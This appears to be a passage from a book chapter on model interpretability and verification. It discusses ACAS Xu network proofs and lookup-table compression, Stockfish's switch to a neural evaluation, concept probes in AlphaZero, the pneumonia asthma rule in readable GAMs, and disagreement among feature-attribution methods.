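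In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. Katz and colleagues proved that none of the 42 networks they tested ever outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching at close range. The proofs took about eight hours in total. Another property required a network to output "weak left" or "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation was large and the previous advisory was "weak left". After eleven hours, the program found an input for which the network output neither. The lookup table gave a different advisory for that input, so the researchers planned to retrain the network.

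These proofs give engineers knowledge of the networks' behaviour but not of the mechanism behind it. They are also only as useful as the properties people think to check. One property was that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. It failed in 35 of 36 networks, and the researchers then decided that this was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic for speed, so its results were not strictly proofs.

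Neural network verification has become a research field of its own, and the collision avoidance networks are still among its standard tests. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) allowed just under two minutes for each of 186 checks on them, some of which originally took days.

### From one decision to a whole encounter

These properties, which Julian and Kochenderfer call sanity checks, each concern a single output at a single moment. A network could satisfy all of them and still steer a drone into a collision through a series of individually reasonable turns. A proof that rules this out has to include how the aircraft move between decisions.

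In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) worked forwards in time. They fixed both speeds and the altitude, let the intruder appear 8,000 feet away, and calculated a region certain to contain every position the aircraft could reach. After twelve days of computing, they had proved that 90.3 percent of the starting situations could not lead to a collision. The rest may also be safe, because the calculated regions are larger than those the aircraft can actually reach.

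Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from the collisions. Their assumptions favoured the networks: perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. The search has five steps:

1. Take every situation in which the two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other with no vertical separation, and divide these situations into about 1.3 million small groups.
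2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier situations, rounded to a grid so that there are finitely many. Keep the ones in which a network orders the turn that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no situations are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the system's range. In the second case, the search has found a complete path from a harmless start to a collision.
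5. Replay that path on the original networks, without rounding.

The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one, the drone is too slow to get out of the way, even though the network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range. Another is more worrying because the drone is already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turns it back. Random testing would rarely have found such cases. In 1.5 million random encounters, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and 0.07 when their vertical separation was shrinking.

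The method can also prove safety. It took 32 minutes to prove that the version with rounded inputs had no collisions when the drone flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. At 964 feet per second, the search found a case where the original networks allowed a collision.

It is less clear how much of this the networks caused, because Bak and Tran searched only the networks, not the table. A slow drone may be unable to escape a fast intruder whatever advisory it gets. One collision does suggest a problem with the networks. A few seconds before it, the advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong right" as the intruder passes directly behind the drone. At that point the angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, so the network's input changes greatly even though the two values describe the same direction. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, suspect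 that this jump also causes errors in a simplified version of the system. They suggest replacing the angle with its sine and cosine, which do not jump.

### Counting the disagreements

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks, one for each previous advisory, with the certified ACAS Xu tables. The networks agreed with the table in 92.3 to 98.5 percent of situations where it gave "clear of conflict", but in only 57.4 to 70.0 percent of those where it ordered a turn. Because most situations need no turn, an overall average would have hidden the low agreement in the situations the system exists to handle.

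These figures probably overstate what compression loses, because the networks seem to have been trained on a different table. Boniol and colleagues used five tables with about 90 million situations each, whereas Julian and colleagues' table had 120 million in total. The networks come from an early prototype, so some of the disagreements may reflect changes that the designers made later. Each network was also trained for a single value of the time until loss of vertical separation, and Boniol and colleagues do not say whether they tested it only on that value. Their count also treats "weak left" and "clear of conflict" as equally wrong when the table's answer is "strong left".

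The better estimate comes from the networks' own table, where the large network kept 90 to 94 percent of the turn advisories. It still changed the other 6 to 10 percent, and engineers would not accept that in ordinary software without knowing which advisories had changed.

### An exact way to shrink the table

Boniol and colleagues' alternative is the binary decision diagram, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that stores identical parts only once. For the rule "(x and y) or (y and z)", a full tree that tests each of the three variables in turn needs seven question boxes. A diagram that tests y first needs only three. If y is false, the answer is no. Otherwise the diagram tests x, and then tests z only if x is false.

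To apply this to ACAS Xu, the researchers wrote each situation in a table as 30 binary digits. Neighbouring situations usually have the same advisory, so large parts of the diagram merge. The researchers numbered the grid so that neighbouring values differ in only one digit, which makes merging more likely. The order of the questions also affects the diagram's size. For one table, a better order cut the diagram from 902,180 question boxes to 483,638.

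The five diagrams compile to a program of about 12 MB that gives the same advisory as the tables at every grid point. On a desktop computer, the program took 0.45 microseconds on average, compared with 1.6 for the networks.

Checking a property is simple too. An engineer builds a second diagram containing every combination of situation and advisory that would violate the property, and a program looks for overlap with the first diagram. If there is none, the property holds. Any overlap is a counterexample.

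When Boniol and colleagues checked the ten Reluplex properties in this way, four failed for at least one table. They conclude that properties proved for the networks can be false for the tables. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Two of the four properties, as Katz and colleagues defined them, concern the scores, which the diagrams do not contain. The other two failed only for previous advisories on which Katz and colleagues had not tested them. But the failures show that a rule that seems obviously right to an engineer can be false for the certified system.

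### Whether ACAS Xu needed a network

The options compare as follows for the tables that Boniol and colleagues used:

| Representation | Total size | Exact advisories | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tables | 4,720 MB | yes | exact |
| 45 networks | 2.4 MB | no | approximate |
| Decision diagrams | 12 MB | yes | none |
| Plain list of advisories | 168 MB | yes | none |

The last row is calculated at three bits per situation, which is enough to record one of five advisories. For the smaller table on which the networks were trained, a list of the best advisories would take up only 45 MB without compression, well below the 120 MB limit. ACAS Xu would therefore not have needed a network if it had needed only the best advisory for each situation.

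But ACAS Xu also uses the scores. When several intruders are nearby, it combines the scores for each of them before choosing. Boniol and colleagues concede that their diagrams cannot do this, and that including the scores would make the diagrams much larger. Julian and colleagues explain that even with one intruder, ACAS Xu averages the scores over several possible positions because sensors are imprecise.

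Of the methods Julian and colleagues tried, the network worked best for the full set of scores. Decision trees of up to 100 MB chose the wrong advisory in more than 6 percent of situations, compared with 2 percent for a network one-fortieth of the size. This was a good reason to use a network, although a narrower one than the size of the table suggests.

A compromise is to keep the network and add a small table of the grid points where it is wrong. Christensen and colleagues call this a safety net. They find the errors by running the trained network on every grid point, and the system checks the table before using the network. Overfitting, which spoiled the network for the bedroom in Dübendorf, is useful here because the network is only used on grid points it was trained on. In simplified versions of ACAS X, the networks were right for at least 97 percent of the points. The combined system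 was almost a thousand times smaller than the full lookup table for horizontal turns, and more than ten times smaller for climbs and descents.

With a safety net, nobody has to understand the network, because engineers have checked every answer it can give. This holds only if the system rounds each situation to a grid point, as the table does. The most compact versions were trained to output only the best advisory, so they also lose the scores.

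### Certifying trained weights

Aviation authorities normally approve software by tracing requirements from the aircraft down to the code. Engineers start with a requirement for the whole system, for example that a catastrophic failure must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. They divide it into requirements for each part under the standard ARP4754A. A second standard, DO-178C, requires software developers to show which code fulfils each requirement and which tests confirm it, and to account for any code that no requirement calls for.

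Clavière and colleagues give two reasons why this chain breaks for a trained network. Usually nobody can write a complete requirement for the network, only a set of examples. Even with a complete requirement, training does not guarantee that the network will meet it. A developer also cannot point to the weights that fulfil a particular requirement, because each weight affects many outputs.

ACAS Xu avoids the first problem because its lookup table fully specifies the required behaviour at every grid point. A safety net or a decision diagram solves the second. This makes ACAS Xu an unusually easy case. Neural networks that recognise runways in camera images or drive cars have no such table.

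The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore proposes a different kind of evidence. Its guidance supplements the usual development process with steps for managing the data, training the network and checking the result. As Christensen and colleagues summarise it, applicants must quantify how much the network's errors could grow on new data, test the network against its requirements, and show that it behaves stably under all the conditions in which it is meant to operate, not just in a sample of them. No single method supplies all of this evidence, and researchers have so far fitted learned components into the conventional process only up to the middle of aviation's five levels of criticality.

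In November 2025, EASA began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the specifications cover systems that assist people or work in a team with them. They apply to networks trained on fixed data, with reinforcement learning and generative AI to follow. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would write the framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation.

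The US Federal Aviation Administration has also issued initial guidance, and European and American standards bodies are jointly drafting AS6983, a standard for learned components. Researchers have followed that draft to write a certification argument for a version of ACAS Xu that includes a safety net. The argument depends on the system agreeing exactly with the lookup table.

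## Chess engines: the hand-written evaluation is deleted

Engineers can still check the ACAS Xu networks against the lookup table, because they kept the table. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, added a neural network alongside their hand-written analytical model in 2020, then deleted the analytical model in 2023.

A chess engine has two main parts. The search tries possible moves, the replies to them and so on, often through millions of positions. The evaluation gives a number to the positions the search reaches, showing which side is better and by how much. Stockfish's developers kept the search and replaced the evaluation.

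### A score made of textbook terms

Stockfish used a hand-written evaluation from its first release in 2008 until 2020, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025). Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, list its 13 terms, which would be familiar to readers of chess strategy books. The material term adds up the values of the pieces, mobility counts the safe squares each piece can move to, and king safety measures threats against the king. Other terms penalise isolated pawns, reward rooks on open files, or scale down the score in endings that are hard to win.

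Part of the code, which the University of Vermont reproduces on a course page, shows how simple the structure was. For most terms, the program calculates a value for one player, subtracts the same value for the other, and adds the difference to the total. It does this twice, with one set of values suited to the middlegame and another to the endgame, and then blends the two totals:

$$E = p\sum_i m_i + (1-p)\sum_i e_i$$

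Here m and e are the middlegame and endgame values of each term, and p falls from 1 to 0 as pieces leave the board. Suppose White has given up a pawn to attack the black king. With round numbers in place of Stockfish's own, and measured in pawns, four of the terms might be:

| Term (White minus Black) | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---|---|
| Material | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Mobility | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| King safety | +0.9 | 0.0 |
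| Pawn structure | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Total | +0.2 | −1.2 |

With nearly all the pieces on the board and p at 0.9, White is ahead by 0.06. If the players exchange queens and p drops to 0.6, White is behind by 0.36, even before the program recalculates king safety for an attack without a queen. As the table shows, White falls behind because its main compensation for the pawn is the attack, which is worth nothing in the endgame. A chess teacher would also advise White to keep the queens on. Stockfish could record the terms separately with a trace function, which appears in Hugging Face's copy of the source code, *evaluate.cpp*.

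Stockfish's developers knew what each number in the hand-written evaluation rewarded, but often the only reason for its exact size was that the program won more games with it. Chessprogramming wiki's *Addendum6LCEC 2012* (2012), a set of suggestions for evaluation terms, proposes a bonus of 0.05 pawns for two rooks on the same closed file because a small bonus "would not hurt". The developers tested such ideas by playing thousands of games between versions of the program. According to Towards Data Science's *Dissecting Stockfish Part 2*, many of their contributions were small changes to the weights that gained a little strength.

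The terms also explained only part of a decision. The score for a move comes from a position several moves later, so a player who wanted to understand the score had to follow the search to that position first.

### The network of August 2020

Stockfish's developers added NNUE, an efficiently updatable neural network, in August 2020. It was first developed for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Its inputs are the locations of the pieces, not concepts such as mobility or king safety.

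Each input is a yes-or-no fact such as "there is a white knight on f3 and the white king is on g1". According to the Chessprogramming wiki, there are 64 × (64 × 10 + 1) = 41,024 inputs for each king. Each of the king's 64 possible squares has 64 inputs for each of the ten other kinds of piece, plus one input left over from shogi. The first layer turns each king's inputs into 256 numbers, and three small layers turn the resulting 512 numbers into a score. The first layer has about 10.5 million weights, and the other three have about 17,000 in total.

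The large first layer is cheap to run because a move changes very little of it. Each input that is switched on contributes a fixed list **w** of 256 numbers, and the layer adds up these lists to get a total **a**. If a knight moves from g1 to f3, the program only has to subtract one list and add another:

$$\mathbf{a}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{a}_{\text{old}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{knight on g1}} + \mathbf{w}_{\text{knight on f3}}$$

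A king move takes more computation because it changes every input tied to that king. But most moves don't involve the king, so an ordinary processor can run the network on millions of positions during a search.

The developers trained the network on the scores that searches of moderate depth gave to millions of positions. Stockfish had no network before this, so those searches probably used the hand-written terms. If so, the network learned from the model it replaced, as the ACAS Xu networks did. Unlike them, it learned to predict the result of looking several moves ahead, so it could become better than the hand-written evaluation of a single position.

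It was better from the start. In a test match of 60,000 fast games against the classical version, the new one won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, which is 63 percent of the points. Chess players express such results in Elo points, where a lead of D points corresponds to an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

The match therefore put the network 93 Elo points ahead. A second match, with longer games and more processing power, gave a lead of 89 points. Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games against Stockfish 11 as it lost.

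The lead kept growing because the developers improved the network and left the old evaluation as it was. *SF wiki exploration*, which quotes Stockfish's own documentation, puts the final gap at about 250 points, or an expected score of 81 percent. *PAWN* (2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3692 and the original version an estimated 2747, although better search accounts for some of the difference.

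### Deleting a quarter of the program

By 2023, Stockfish used the classical evaluation only when one side had so much more material that the game was nearly decided. In those positions its speed mattered more than its errors. *Remove classical evaluation*, the note that accompanied the deletion, reports that the old code made up roughly a quarter of the program and was worth only about 2 Elo points. The developers had kept it through five releases, partly because they thought it might suggest new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but that "did not materialize".

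Stockfish's developers accepted a small loss of strength to remove the hand-written evaluation. In three test matches of 100,000 games each, the version without it was 1.7 to 2.4 Elo points weaker. It scored 49.7 percent in the first match. The hand-written evaluation's last job had been to quickly evaluate easily decided positions. Stockfish 16.1, the first release without it, uses a second neural network for this.

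The developers had hoped to use their hand-written evaluation, which they called probably the best of its class, to improve the network. In three years nobody found a way to do so, and this was one reason they deleted it. Perhaps the network had already learned everything useful in it, or perhaps few people tried because training a better network was the quickest way to make the engine stronger.

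Some users were unhappy about the deletion. Soszynski (2023), in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, asked a computer chess forum what the option to switch off the network did now that the development version had dropped the old code. The developer of ShashChess, an engine based on Stockfish, replied that deleting it was a very bad idea. He argued that the old terms matched those in strategy books and that a programmer could switch them on or off to imitate a human player of a given level, whereas Stockfish's handicap mode makes random mistakes. He added that players could compare the two evaluations to see where human understanding stops and "the 'inhuman' takes over".

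Other programmers were unmoved. In *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, syzygy and Corbit (2023) pointed out that anyone could keep using an old version or maintain a copy with the old code. According to syzygy, the standard program had never let users adjust the individual terms, and its goal is to play as well as possible, not to teach. If later changes made the old code hard to keep working, that would only show how much effort the developers had saved by removing it.

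The reply is convincing about the code, which is still public and which ShashChess has kept for its handicap mode, but it does not answer the complaint about understanding. Comparing the old evaluation with the current network can turn up positions where they differ, but the old terms cannot explain why, because the network does not use them. The terms are still useful as a vocabulary. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* uses the Stockfish 8 terms to study a different engine, partly so that chess players can follow the results.

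Stockfish's developers wrote its search, know how they trained the network, and can measure the effect of any change to within a point or two of Elo. But they can't say why the network gives a particular position +0.6 instead of +0.2. A score of +1.00 used to mean an advantage worth one pawn. According to *Interpretation of the Stockfish evaluation*, it now means a 50 percent chance of winning, because the network's scores are much less closely tied to material. The new unit no longer refers to anything on the board, though it is more useful as a prediction.

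### Looking for human concepts in AlphaZero

Researchers have tried to recover some of this understanding, mostly from DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, without human games or hand-written evaluation terms. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the game's result. A search then explores the promising moves further.

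McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used linear probes to look for human concepts in the network. Each probe is a weighted sum of a layer's activity, like the ones researchers used to look for the force in the orbit networks. The concepts were Stockfish 8's evaluation terms and 116 others that the team programmed, such as whether a player has both bishops. The team fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others. They repeated this for every layer and many stages of training, which showed when and where in the network each concept appeared.

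Many concepts could not be read from the raw input or from an untrained network, but became readable after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Probe accuracy usually rose through the first ten of the network's 20 layers and then levelled off.

McGrath and colleagues also asked which concepts predicted AlphaZero's evaluation. They fitted a formula using only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 steps, the fitted weights were close to the values beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen. Material mattered early in training, while king safety and mobility became important later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, had reached a similar view before seeing these results, by studying games between successive versions. The version at 16,000 steps evaluated material poorly and lost all 100 games to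 the one at 32,000. The later versions differed mainly in how well they evaluated attacks on the king.

Pálsson and Björnsson applied similar methods to Stockfish's network. They too found piece values close to the usual ones, and showed that the network can detect certain threats without search.

A probe may be able to read a concept that the network does not use, as with the force in the orbit transformer. In AlphaZero, probes could read Stockfish's "imbalance" term, which rewards combinations such as a pair of bishops, from early layers but not from the last shared one, and the term had almost no weight in predicting the evaluation. Pálsson (2024) found in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* that, in general, a concept's importance is only moderately correlated with how well a probe can read it.

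Probes can also detect only the concepts that researchers think to test for. As AlphaZero grew stronger, its activity matched Stockfish's "threats" term less closely, and most of the patterns that McGrath and colleagues extracted from the later layers remain unexplained. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in another grandmaster-level network. Probes for concepts such as control of the centre were up to 85 percent accurate in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper ones.

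Some of AlphaZero's preferences may not reflect chess knowledge. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, experts consider two replies for Black about equally good. In two of four training runs, the network gave one reply a probability of around 90 percent, and in the other two it gave the other reply over 85 percent. A player who learned from a single run would pick up a strong preference that depended on the random starting weights.

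### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

If the later layers hold knowledge that people lack, a list of human concepts will not reveal it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract such knowledge without naming it first. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activity, like the patterns a sparse autoencoder finds, but used AlphaZero's search to find it:

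1. Take positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, prefer different moves. These are likely to involve something it learned late.
2. Run the search, and record the line of play it chooses and some worse lines it rejects.
3. Find a list of numbers **v**, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that separates the chosen line from the rejected ones. If **z** is the network's activity after t moves, this means

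$$\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{\text{chosen}} \;\ge\; \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{\text{rejected}} \quad \text{for every } t$$

4. Collect other positions where the same **v** separates good lines from bad ones. These are the concept's examples.
5. Test whether the concept is teachable. Train an early version of AlphaZero, which rarely finds the right moves in these positions, on some of the examples and test it on the rest.
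6. Test whether the concept is new. Keep it only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstruct **v** better than patterns from human games do.

The teachability step removed 97.6 percent of the candidates, and the novelty step removed 27.1 percent of those left. For the concepts that survived, a short course of examples taught the early version as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play would have. Versions trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. But the versions trained on a concept's examples also did better on random positions, so some of the benefit may have come from unusually instructive examples rather than from the concept.

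Schut and colleagues then taught the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
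|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 percent correct to 47 percent. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The advanced pawn weakens the black king, and a few moves later White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. With the pawn still on h7, the same sacrifice would lose. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, but using it to prepare a long-term queen sacrifice is unfamiliar. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first, and two of four afterwards.

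Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, and it is too small to show much more than that such teaching is possible. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, which would make the gain less certain than it appears. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, so the standard error should be at least 0.3 if they calculated it across concepts in the usual way.

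A bigger problem is that no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions for comparison, although the early versions of the network did. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think players at this level are less susceptible because they routinely look for hidden ideas.

Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, nobody can write them down. The method produces a list of numbers and a set of examples, and the researchers warn that their descriptions of the concepts may be incomplete. A grandmaster who learns a concept this way may better understand chess, the target, but still can't say what AlphaZero computes. Stockfish's old evaluation terms were weaker, but a programmer could read, debate and change them.

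*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) presents BinProp, a method for explaining moves in a form that people can check. A language model explains a move with yes-or-no conditions, which the researchers score by how well they generalise. With Anthropic's Fable 5, BinProp scored 0.296. An earlier method, which bases its commentary on probes of 21 concepts in the engine Leela Chess Zero, scored 0.051, and a simple baseline scored 0.031. The comparison somewhat favours BinProp, because the researchers had to translate the older method's commentary into code and gave it zero when the translation failed their checks. For a knight move in a game Anatoly Karpov played in 1980, the older method's commentary mentioned only that the knight was in the centre. BinProp's explanation combined attacking pressure with material balance and king safety, two of the terms that Stockfish's developers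 had deleted.

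## Pneumonia risk: a readable model that exposed a dangerous rule

Stockfish's developers deleted their readable model because a neural network won more games, but in the mid-1990s a group of medical researchers decided not to use a neural network on patients, even though it predicted better than anything else they had tried. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why, and describes what a newer kind of readable model revealed about the same data.

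The researchers wanted to estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of dying before the decision on whether to admit them. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and safer for that group.

The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They compared a neural network with logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability. On one dataset, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77. On a second dataset, the network scored only about 0.02 higher.

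### The asthma rule

One of the less accurate methods learned if-then rules that people could read. According to one of its rules, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

The pattern was real, though any doctor would find it odd. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that predicts what happens under the usual care should therefore give them a low risk. But if doctors used its predictions to decide who gets that care, they would send asthmatic patients home. The network for the bedroom in Dübendorf went wrong in a similar way, because its data also recorded the results of people's decisions.

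Testing the model on held-out patients would not have revealed the problem. Those patients had received the same care, so the rule would have improved the model's test score.

The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the rule too. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthmatic patients. But they had found the asthma rule only because a different model happened to be readable, and they could not tell what else the network had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead because, although it had also learned that asthma lowers risk, they could see the weight and change it.

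### A model made of graphs

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset with a generalised additive model, or GAM. Statisticians invented GAMs in the 1980s. Like logistic regression, a GAM adds up one contribution per input, but each contribution can follow a curve instead of a straight line. The version used here also has terms for pairs of inputs:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

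Here p is the probability of death, each x is an input such as age, and each f is a curve or surface the computer fits to the data. The left side is the log-odds, a scale on which contributions can be added. The constant β₀ sets the average risk.

Suppose the average risk is 10 percent, or −2.2 in log-odds. In the fitted model, being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5 °C adds at least 1. An 86-year-old with such a fever, whose other terms are average, has log-odds of about −0.85, or a 30 percent risk. If asthma contributed −0.3 (a made-up figure), the risk would fall to 24 percent.

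The data covered 14,199 patients, 10.9 percent of whom died, and included 46 inputs from medical histories, examinations, blood tests and chest X-rays. The program builds a curve for each input from many small decision trees that use only that input. It then looks for pairs of inputs that explain some of the remaining error. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the model has 56 terms. Anyone can plot a single-input term as a graph and a pair as a heat map.

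Caruana and colleagues also trained the model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, using data on almost 300,000 patients. The AUCs were:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

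The old neural network is not in the table, but a lead of 0.02 over logistic regression would put it at about 0.86. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a talk on this work, also describes the new model as equal to the best of the old networks. Much of the new model's advantage over logistic regression probably comes from the curves. Doctors had divided age and other measurements into ranges for the logistic regression, and the GAM lost about 0.01 when it had to use the same ranges.

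### Finding and repairing the asthma term

A clinician checks this model by reading its graphs, which all use the same scale, with points above zero meaning higher risk. The asthma graph steps down from "no" to "yes", so in the model, asthma lowers the predicted risk. The clinician can correct this by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing the graph so that asthma raises the risk. The other graphs stay the same because the model only adds its terms together.

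In the graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably for the same reason as asthma. The graph for heart rate had a strange shape because 91 percent of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. Whoever prepared the data had apparently entered zero for every normal reading, so no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120 beats per minute.

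According to Caruana and colleagues, researchers on the original project had not noticed the problems with lung disease and chest pain, although their logistic regression presumably had readable weights for both. A readable model therefore helps only if somebody looks at the right term and knows enough medicine to see that it is wrong. The asthma rule was easy to catch because it contradicts what doctors know, but a plausible false pattern would probably have gone unnoticed.

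Even experts may not know what the right curve is. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale et al., 2022) describes how a physician and three researchers edited the pneumonia model with a program called GAM Changer. They removed the effect of asthma, which gave asthmatic patients an average risk, though they thought the true risk might be higher. The curve for age dropped sharply after 100, which may have been because the data included so few patients that old, or because people who live that long are unusually robust. The team flattened the drop because wrongly denying care seemed worse than wrongly giving it. Of the 28 patients affected in their sample, the edited model wrongly classified two more survivors as likely deaths, so the safer model was slightly less accurate by the usual measure.

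Wang and colleagues also watched seven data scientists edit a model of loan repayment. Five agreed that one unexpected part of a curve made sense. Two of those five changed it anyway, and another would not change it without asking a finance expert. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

Another remedy is to add the information the model lacked. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests retraining with an extra input closely tied to asthma, presumably the intensity of care, after which the asthma term would probably show a higher risk. But the model has to make its prediction before the hospital has decided on care, so users would have to enter the treatment they were considering. The prediction would then be a causal claim, and Caruana and colleagues warn against reading their graphs as causal. Adding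 or removing inputs and retraining the model would change some of the remaining graphs.

A large enough GAM is also hard to read. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues looked only at the six that raised the risk most for each of three patients. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that even single terms are often too irregular to compare with what experts know. He restricted every pair term to a simple bell-shaped surface. On six datasets, the resulting models were about as accurate as ordinary GAMs and slightly less accurate than GAMs with unrestricted pair terms.

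### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) concludes from cases like this one that decisions about health or liberty should use readable models from the start, even though medicine has often used treatments before anyone knew how they worked. Many researchers instead accept black boxes, which she defines as models that are too complicated for anyone to follow or that their owners keep secret, and build a second model to explain them.

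Her main objection to the second model is that it must sometimes be wrong, because if it always agreed with the black box, nobody would need the black box. If it agrees 90 percent of the time, a user can't tell whether a particular decision is among the other 10 percent.

An explanation can also match all of a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model makes them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated the score with a simple formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the formula could have fitted well even if COMPAS never used race.

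As an alternative, she presents a model that a computer found by searching for the best short list of rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who is:

- male and aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
- of any age with more than three previous offences.

On data from Broward County in Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin points out that typing errors are likely with so many entries. If 1% of entries are wrong and the errors are independent, nearly three quarters of the forms will contain at least one error.

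The comparison reflects badly on COMPAS but is weak evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin thinks it would be readable if the company published it. The comparison better supports her policy proposal, which would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. She also suggests a weaker rule that would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

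### Why attributions disagree

The most common after-the-fact explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the responsibility for a prediction. SHAP and LIME are two popular methods. Attributions can conflict even when every method works as intended. Suppose a model adds one point of risk if a patient is both over 80 and feverish, and otherwise adds nothing. For an 85-year-old with a high fever, the point could be divided in several ways:

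| How the method measures influence | Fever | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one input and see how far the score falls | 1 | 1 |
| Start from a healthy 40-year-old, add the inputs in every order and average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same, starting from a healthy 85-year-old | 1 | 0 |
| Change one input very slightly | 0 | 0 |

SHAP works roughly like the second and third rows, which differ only in the baseline, the imaginary patient used for comparison. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) likewise notes that a relevant input can become irrelevant when the baseline changes. Each of the four rows correctly answers a slightly different question, but a doctor who sees only one row would not know which question it answers.

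*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods using eight kinds of model and four datasets, and found that the methods often disagreed. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84 percent had met the problem in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports typical rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people treat as interchangeable (1 would mean the same order of importance). It argues that much of this disagreement is expected because the methods compute different quantities. It also cites a proof that no attribution method can satisfy all of a short list of desirable properties.

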